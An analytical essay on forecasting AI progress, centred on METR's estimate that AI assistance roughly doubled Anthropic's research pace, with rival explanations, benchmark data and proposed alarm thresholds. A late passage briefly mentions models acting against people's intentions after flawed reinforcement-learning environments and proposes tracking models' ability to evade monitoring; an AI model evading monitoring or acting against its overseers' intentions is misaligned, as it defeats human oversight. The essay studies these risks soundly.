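Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts a lot after METR's report. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. To think a speed-up of 1.7 times more likely than not, someone who had given it a 4% chance would need evidence more than 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it. The AECI alone is not strong enough evidence, since some reasonable analyses of it give a speed-up of only 1.1 times. Someone who updates this far is mostly trusting METR's judgment of evidence that it could not publish.

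### One jump with Mythos

METR compares the slopes before and after October 2025, but a one-time jump in capability between the two periods could also have raised the ratio of the slopes. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, previously Anthropic's largest, and their size may have produced such a jump without a lasting change in the pace of progress.

Mowshowitz thinks this was a valid case to make from the public models alone. But the unreleased models kept improving quickly after the jump, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. One with a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the data well. When the slope changed ten weeks after the jump instead, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model,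 it became 1.69 times as steep.

Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same pretrained models. If so, they add less independent evidence than the number of points suggests. Still, a jump alone fits the later scores poorly, while a jump plus a smaller change in slope fits them about as well as METR's version does.

### A late copy of OpenAI's speed-up

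The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI assistance was the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024, nostalgebraist argued shortly after METR's report that the industry-wide break of 2024 was really a break in OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this account, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were too weak to help much in 2024.

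This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, because OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier trend. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist therefore disagree mainly about why the fast pace has lasted.

Some of Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's public index are hard to reconcile with this account. The company's score rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 to 141.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 15 points in a year. Part of that rise came from a low starting point, since Claude 3 Opus was nearly 3 points below the trend, but the remaining 12 points are still about twice the old industry pace of 6 points a year. Anthropic seems to have shared at least partly in the 2024 speed-up.

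From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the pace was 16 points a year, almost the same as before. There are too few scores to rule out a slow stretch in 2025 followed by a fast one. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 173 in November, 10.5 points above Claude Fable 5 five months earlier. Perhaps 2 of those points come from Epoch AI refitting its index, and without them the pace was about 20 points a year. If so, the clearest speed-up in Anthropic's public models came in the second half of 2026, later than nostalgebraist's explanation implies. dprkay reached a similar view from the AECI, guessing that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

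### AI doing the research

If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as models improve, at least until researchers run short of compute or ideas. Other companies whose researchers have similar models should also speed up, even if they had their reasoning breakthrough in 2024.

Data that OpenAI published in November partly test the second prediction. They show the *pretraining loss* of its models over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. A faster fall in loss therefore can't come directly from reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR rearranged the data and found that the improvement sped up around March 2026.

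gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply all the accumulated improvements in a few months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have included it among the possible explanations. It would make the OpenAI data a catch-up, and so poor evidence for AI-driven acceleration at either company.

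Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it. In Cotra's model, though, steady growth in staff only maintains the old pace, because each new idea takes more work than the last. Hiring could explain a doubling only if Anthropic had hired much faster than before or found much better people.

### The internal score of 186.3

Lifland (2026) points out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Kaplan's article, published on 4 December, also mentions an unreleased Anthropic model with an AECI score of 186.3. Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. A commenter on the Shortform calculated that Anthropic would have reached 185 in mid-November if it had kept up its pace between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Adding growth to 4 December at 29 points a year, the rate dprkay reads from METR's graph, gives 186.5, so the new model is almost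 exactly on the fast trend.

This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because nobody outside Anthropic knows when the model was ready. Another commenter estimates that public models are two to three months behind internal ones. Suppose staff had Claude Fable 5.2 from late August and the new model from early December. The expected gain between them would be about 4 points at the old pace of 15 points a year and 8 at the new pace. The actual gain was 6.9. If each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, similar to Epoch AI's uncertainty about GPT-4, that gain is only 1.3 times as likely at the new pace as at the old one.

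The scale may also have changed. Anthropic's system card gives 177.12 for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out alongside Fable 5.2. The second commenter suspects that this figure uses a slightly different weighting. Subtracting it from 186.3 would give a gain of 9.2 points.

Later models will provide a better test. The next table starts from 186.3 in December 2026. For AI-driven research, it assumes the annual pace doubles each year, which is one of many possibilities.

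| Explanation | Pace after December 2026 | AECI in June 2027 | AECI in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump with Mythos | back to 15 points a year | 194 | 201 |
| Late copy of OpenAI's speed-up | steady at 29 points a year | 201 | 215 |
| AI doing more of the research | 29 points a year and rising | 204 | 228 |

By June, a forecaster should be able to see whether progress has returned to the old pace. The other two explanations would still be only 3 points apart, which is too little to distinguish them with one or two models. Doing so from scores alone could take most of 2027.

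### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's November report on research acceleration contains the kind of data that Anthropic withheld. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, considers it evidence against METR's conclusion. The number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, even though researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July and a naive reading of their code output would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a large effect at OpenAI too.

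The flat number of experiments counts against one version of the AI explanation, in which researchers try many more ideas, as one of them described to METR. It counts less against Cotra's version. Even if compute limits how many experiments a company can run, extra labour can help researchers choose better experiments, prepare them more carefully and learn more from the results. Experiments can also become larger, which a count does not show.

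*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to question how much benchmark gains mean for real research. It compares the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success inside the companies with the length implied by their ECI scores. For the same models, the ECI-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September, the ECI implies 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

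Naam's gap depends partly on a conversion from index points to hours, and small errors in that conversion grow quickly because the hours double every few points. Some internal tasks may also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the model. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two.

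Even if the gap is this large, it does not directly contradict METR, because a model can be poor at messy work and still be improving twice as fast on tasks that are easy to grade. Naam's stronger evidence is that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. That is a reason to doubt that faster AECI growth means equally fast growth in useful research ability, and therefore to doubt that the acceleration will reinforce itself as quickly as Cotra fears.

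### TasteVal

To speed up research without many more experiments, AI has to be good at choosing which ones to run, an ability researchers call *research taste*. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of it on eight AI research problems. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. At least two of the 24 human experts recruited for the study attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt is the baseline.

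Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*, the compute the expert needed to reach a score divided by the compute the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted separate trends before and after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3.0 months afterwards, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. But they found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

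The two measures can differ because an expert's progress may slow near the end of an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.91 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 10% higher at every stage reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, a multiplier of 2, even though its results are only 10% better. The multiplier is more relevant if experiments are the bottleneck, but it can make modest gains look like a dramatic trend. The problems also have quick feedback and clear scores, which makes them easier for AI than much of the research at a company.

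TasteVal supports the view that AI's contribution started late. If the multiplier doubled every three months, the best model nine months before Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of about 0.3, well below the human experts' multiplier. AI with such poor judgment could have written code faster in late 2025, but it probably didn't improve the choice of experiments. This agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered more at first.

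### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has to decide whether its progress has met a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will respond to dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

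In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains. Brinsa describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

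METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

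The AECI estimate cannot settle the disagreement. Treating its confidence interval as a rough probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes a slow stretch, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

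Other parts of the wording favour Cotra. The threshold counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and that there is no obvious bottleneck ahead, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that it neither sees nor expects a doubling. Whether the ratio is just above or just below 2 may affect the company's obligations, but it hardly changes forecasts. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a ratio of 2.1 instead of 1.9 adds only 3 points over the next year.

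## What the cases share, and which signals should change a forecast

In most of the cases so far, forecasters had to decide before the data were clear whether an old trend still held. The table compares the inertia priors they used and how long they took to abandon them.

| Case | Inertia prior | Did it fail? | Kind of break | Earliest public signal | Delay before forecasters moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
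| Recessions, 1992–2014 | Growth stays near its usual rate | In 12% of cases | Temporary fall | Small cuts to forecasts in the year before | Six months or more |
| Solar power, 2002–2025 | Yearly additions stay flat | Yes | Slope change | Several projections in a row too low | More than ten years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Record crossing times keep their trend | Yes | Level shift | Rising speeds of rockets | No recorded forecasts |
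| MATH benchmark, 2021–22 | Odds of a right answer double yearly | Yes | Jump, then faster growth | First-year gains on other benchmarks | Still too low four months after the jump |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Six index points a year | Yes | Slope change, probably with a jump | OpenAI's charts for o1, September 2024 | A few months |
| AI benchmarks, 2025 | The new, faster trend continues | Mostly held | None | None | None |
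| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | Revenue doubles or triples in a year | Yes | Slope change, partly from adding companies together | Each company's own growth rate, late 2024 | Less than a year |
| Driverless cars, 2015–2026 | No service by the next promised date | Held for years, then failed | Slow start, then rapid growth | Public service near Phoenix, October 2020 | None, as most forecasts came too early |
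| Radiologists, 2016–2026 | Hospitals keep hiring | Held | None | None | None, as the forecast of change was wrong |
| Freelance projects, 2025–26 | AI's success rate stays near 2.5% | Yes | Rapid rise | Other benchmarks that rose quickly from a low start | No recorded forecasts |
| Millennium problems, 2026 | One solution in 25 years | Yes | Jump in the rate of solutions | Hassabis's statement, January 2025 | About 20 months |
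| Anthropic, 2026 | The pace of 2024–25 continues | Disputed | Slope change, jump or both | Score of the first Mythos model, April 2026 | Seven months |

Several of the worst misses came when forecasters updated their starting point to match new data but kept the old rate of change. The International Energy Agency did this with solar power every year, and AI experts seem to have done it with the MATH benchmark after Minerva's result. Forecasters did best in 2025, when they extended the trend that reasoning models had just set. The inertia prior held longest for radiologists and driverless cars, where patients, regulators or employers had to act before a better system changed anything.

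The rows are not a random sample, because people write about forecasts that failed or caused an argument. The share of failures in the table is therefore not an estimate of how often inertia fails in general.

### How much a signal is worth

A useful signal appears often before breaks and seldom at other times, so it has a high likelihood ratio.

Only the recession data include enough cases to calculate the ratio of how often a warning appears in years with the event to how often it appears in other years. The average growth forecast made in April of the same year was below zero in 84 of 153 recession years and in 27 of 1,153 other years, a ratio of 23. Such a forecast raises the chance of a recession from 12% to 76%. The same warning a year earlier had a ratio of only 4.7 and was much rarer. The procedure that Ho and colleagues tested on simulated AI models had a false-alarm rate of 38%,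 so its ratio cannot be higher than 2.6.

Nobody has counts like these for AI, so forecasters have to judge each signal from a handful of cases. They should look for a signal's false alarms as carefully as for its successes.

### New training methods and unreleased models

A new training method is the best early signal in these cases if its developers publish results showing that more training or computation keeps helping. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed this, and later models confirmed it within seven months.

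The same signal misled people in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. One version of that forecast was a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours in February 2026, so the eight-hour forecast was about six months early. Greenblatt expected only a modest speed-up at Anthropic in 2026, which was probably too low.

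The gains from a new method can also run out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its estimates in January 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. A company can raise that share from 1% to 30% only once. Such a method justifies a higher forecast for the next year or so, but is weaker evidence about later years.

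Results from unreleased models shorten the delay by a few months. OpenAI announced o3's scores four months before releasing it, and Anthropic's internal models are the main reason to doubt that its progress in 2026 was a single jump. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that charts published on 4 December include three more internal models, dated August, September and November.

The company chooses what to publish and others can't check it, which weakens this signal. The released o3, for example, scored far lower on FrontierMath than the early version OpenAI had announced. Access to internal data does not remove the problem. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

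### Repeated errors and measures that agree

A run of errors in one direction is easy to track and hard to dismiss. It revealed the fault in solar projections many years before the agency changed its method, and forecasters have now underestimated AI benchmarks in several separate exercises. But a run of errors shows which way to adjust a forecast, not by how much, and it can end, as the one for solar power may have in 2026. After ten years of failed promises about driverless cars, a forecaster who had learned to discount every such claim could have missed Waymo.

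The errors also have to be independent, unlike those on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, which covered similar tests. Misses on benchmarks, revenue and mathematics are better evidence of a general bias.

Independence matters just as much when several measures speed up together. Suppose each of three measures is three times as likely to speed up if there has been a real break as it would be otherwise. The combined likelihood ratio is 27 if their errors are unrelated, but only 3 if they share the same errors.

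The index and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a shared measurement artefact could explain this. Developers build models with benchmarks in mind, so a change in what they train for can raise several scores at once. Another possible artefact, which can be checked, is that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with a small gain in ability, but rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain.

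Leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between early 2023 and October 2024, so the artefact should have made progress look too fast before October 2024 and slower afterwards. Instead, the measured pace rose. The artefact therefore does not explain the speed-up, and correcting for it would make the speed-up larger. The speed-up could still reflect training for benchmarks, a broader worry that the lack of acceleration on WeirdML supports.

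### Saturated benchmarks, feedback loops and spending

Models get near-maximum scores on most benchmarks within a few years even when progress is steady, so a saturated benchmark is weak evidence of a break in the trend. Scores on MMLU were already close to the maximum in 2023, a year before the break that Epoch AI found. A high score is more useful when it removes a specific reason to doubt a forecast, as the June 2026 score on the hardest FrontierMath problems did for forecasts about the Millennium problems.

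A feedback loop can keep raising the pace of progress, as falling prices and growing sales did for solar power over two decades. The evidence for such a loop in AI research comes from one disputed case, and the easiest figures to collect, such as lines of code and staff opinions, overstate the effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three better measures: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A single reading of the first measure would be of little use to a forecaster, but if AI's share of the research rose over time and the pace of progress did not, that would be evidence against a strong loop.

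Spending and use help predict future revenue well, but they are poor guides to jumps in capability. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Growth figures also produce false alarms. Epoch AI's test favoured a slowdown in Anthropic's revenue shortly before revenue grew sevenfold in seven months.

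### Why measurement fails during a jump

Evaluators learn most from tasks that a model solves about half the time. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, the information from one task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.048 when *p* is 95%, so an evaluator needs about five times as many tasks to measure a model that solves 95% of them as precisely as one that solves half. A sudden jump in ability brings the success rate on many tasks close to 100% at once, which makes the score less precise when forecasters most need precision.

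By early 2026, METR's time horizons had become too imprecise to show whether the pace of progress had changed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

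Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first so that evaluators can measure how long they take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite expanded to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Suppose evaluators paid three experts $100 an hour each to attempt thirty 40-hour tasks. Measuring the human times alone would cost $360,000, and a model with a 12-hour horizon that doubled every four months would reach 40 hours in about seven months.

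New tasks can also change the estimated trend even if the models stay the same. When METR expanded its task set, its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for newer models rose. METR re-tested only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A forecaster who compared an old estimate with a new one could have wrongly concluded that progress had sped up by about a quarter.

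In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

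These tasks raise the ceiling and cover work that automatic grading leaves out. They are less useful for detecting a break soon, because a new kind of task has no past trend to compare against. Judging them also takes staff time, and judges can disagree. For a while, the measure with a long history will be one with little room left for higher scores.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that no unmistakable sign will settle such doubts. (Artificial general intelligence means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored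 the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

If each of the three had acted as a lone student does, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups. Yudkowsky attributes the lower actual rate to people's fear of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, which often means only a drill or a fault. But people leave when the bell rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought no signal would have this effect for advanced AI. Experts would keep disagreeing until it arrived, and important inventions often seem decades away, even to scientists, a few years before they appear.

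The mathematical results of 2026 fit the last part of his argument very well. A year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the median Metaculus forecast was 2059. The reaction to METR's report on Anthropic also fits. Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply, while Mowshowitz hardly changed his, pointing out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had implied a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before the report. Two weeks after the report, Naam told readers that it was time to update towards slower progress.

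Other cases count against him. Respondents to the 2025 survey adjusted to reasoning models within months, without any event that everyone accepted as decisive. Metaculus forecasters nearly doubled their revenue forecast as figures came in, perhaps because people who submit a number to a website have less reason to fear looking foolish than students in a room. Specialists accepted that the Riemann proof was correct within a day of computers checking it, though they can still disagree about what it implies for AI.

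The cases support Yudkowsky's claim that no single signal will convince everyone, but not the stronger conclusion that forecasters will fail to respond in time. None of them involves the kind of AI he had in mind, so they test his argument only indirectly. His example of a fire alarm also suggests a remedy. An alarm works because people have agreed beforehand what to do when it rings, and companies or forecasters can likewise agree what to do when a measure reaches a given number.

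### A threshold for the pace of progress

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) proposes one agreement of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the thresholds are worded differently. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". OpenAI's requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's requires progress to double.

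Anterola and colleagues show that the two numerical versions can amount to the same extra progress. Three months at five times the normal pace add (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1 year of progress beyond the trend, and a year at twice the normal pace also adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year. They choose the five-fold version as a minimum for all three companies.

The rule compares a company's latest record-setting model with an earlier one released at least three months before. If *C* is the capability score, *t* the release date and *r*₀ the baseline pace, the company crosses the threshold when

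(*C*_new − *C*_old) / (*t*_new − *t*_old) ≥ 5*r*₀.

The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If the pace doubles every year and the baseline is always the previous year, the ratio is always 2 and never reaches the threshold of 5. With a fixed baseline, the ratio is 2, then 4, then 8, so the rule triggers in the third year.

Anthropic's baseline is 16.4 points a year, the pace between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and 134 days later, in April 2026, the first Mythos model scored 161. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the baseline and well short of 5 times. It was still a public sign of a possible speed-up seven months before METR's report, but because it rests on only two models, it could equally have been a one-time jump.

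To reach a five-fold threshold, Anthropic would have to gain about 20 points in three months, which would take more than eight months at METR's doubled pace. If each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the ratio over three months has a standard error of 0.86. The rule would then almost never give a false alarm, but it would also miss almost every true doubling. A company that kept up a doubled pace for two years would make two extra years of progress, twice what the rule is meant to catch, without triggering it.

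A longer window is better for detecting a doubling, because the standard error falls to 0.22 over twelve months. A trigger at 1.5 times the baseline would then give a false alarm about 1% of the time and catch a true doubling about 99% of the time, if errors in the scores were the only noise. The drawback is a delay of up to a year. Forecasters could use this twelve-month trigger as a warning and keep the five-fold rule for emergencies.

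Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their rule measures past progress, since a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help, and that it cannot show whether AI caused the speed-up. They argue that faster progress may warrant more safety measures whatever its cause.

### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026, when he published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

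Pretraining loss is the average log score of a model's next-token predictions. A loss of 2, in natural logarithms, means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e², or about 7.4, equally likely tokens. A company knows the loss before the second stage of training begins, so it can give early warning. Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

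His main objection is that loss leaves out the progress made by reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures he gives, with capability scores from Anthropic's index:

| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. A forecaster who watched only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, the clearest break in the AI record. Caputo (2025) had warned lawmakers of the same problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, because their rules assumed that capability came from larger pretraining runs while companies were turning to reasoning instead.

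Kaplan also objects that a company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

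He proposes tracking three other things alongside loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each captures something loss misses, but METR's experience suggests that the first and third are already hard to measure. Loss is narrower, but it is precise and available early. Forecasters gain most by comparing loss with these broader measures. If capability rises while loss stays flat, as with o1, reinforcement learning is the likely source. If loss starts to fall faster, the change began in pretraining.

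### A procedure for one question

The example question is whether the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be at least 195 on 31 December 2027. The record in early November 2026 was 173.

1. Write down exactly what counts. Epoch AI sometimes refits the index, so the forecaster needs to name the version and say what happens if old scores change.
2. Name the inertia prior and calculate the alternatives. A no-change forecast is 173. Continuing at 15 points a year, roughly the pace since 2024, gives 190.
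3. Check the date of the starting value. An outdated figure caused about half the error in the 2025 revenue forecast.
4. List who else has to act. Here a company must release the model and Epoch AI must test it. A question about jobs or prizes would also depend on employers, regulators or a committee, and those steps usually favour inertia.
5. Give a probability to each possible pace. Suppose the forecaster gives 60% to 15 points a year, 30% to 30 points and 10% to 7 points, with a forecast error of 5 points. The chances of reaching 195 are 16%, 99% and almost zero, for a combined 40%. With only 10% on the fastest pace and 80% on the middle one, the answer falls to 23%, so the forecaster should publish the weights too.
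6. Look for signals, and for each one ask how often it has appeared without a break. Two reports based on the same scores count as one signal.
7. Set a trigger with a date and a value. Suppose the forecaster will check on 1 June 2027 whether the record has reached 186, and expects an error of 3.5 points by then. The chance of this is 9% at the middle pace and 86% at the fastest. If it happens, the probability of the fastest pace rises from 30% to 82%. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 6%.
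8. Write down the new forecasts in advance. With the same assumptions, a record of 188 on that date would raise the chance of reaching 195 to about 91%, and a record of 181 would lower it to about 8%. The forecaster should also name a second measure to use if the index has run out of hard benchmarks by June.
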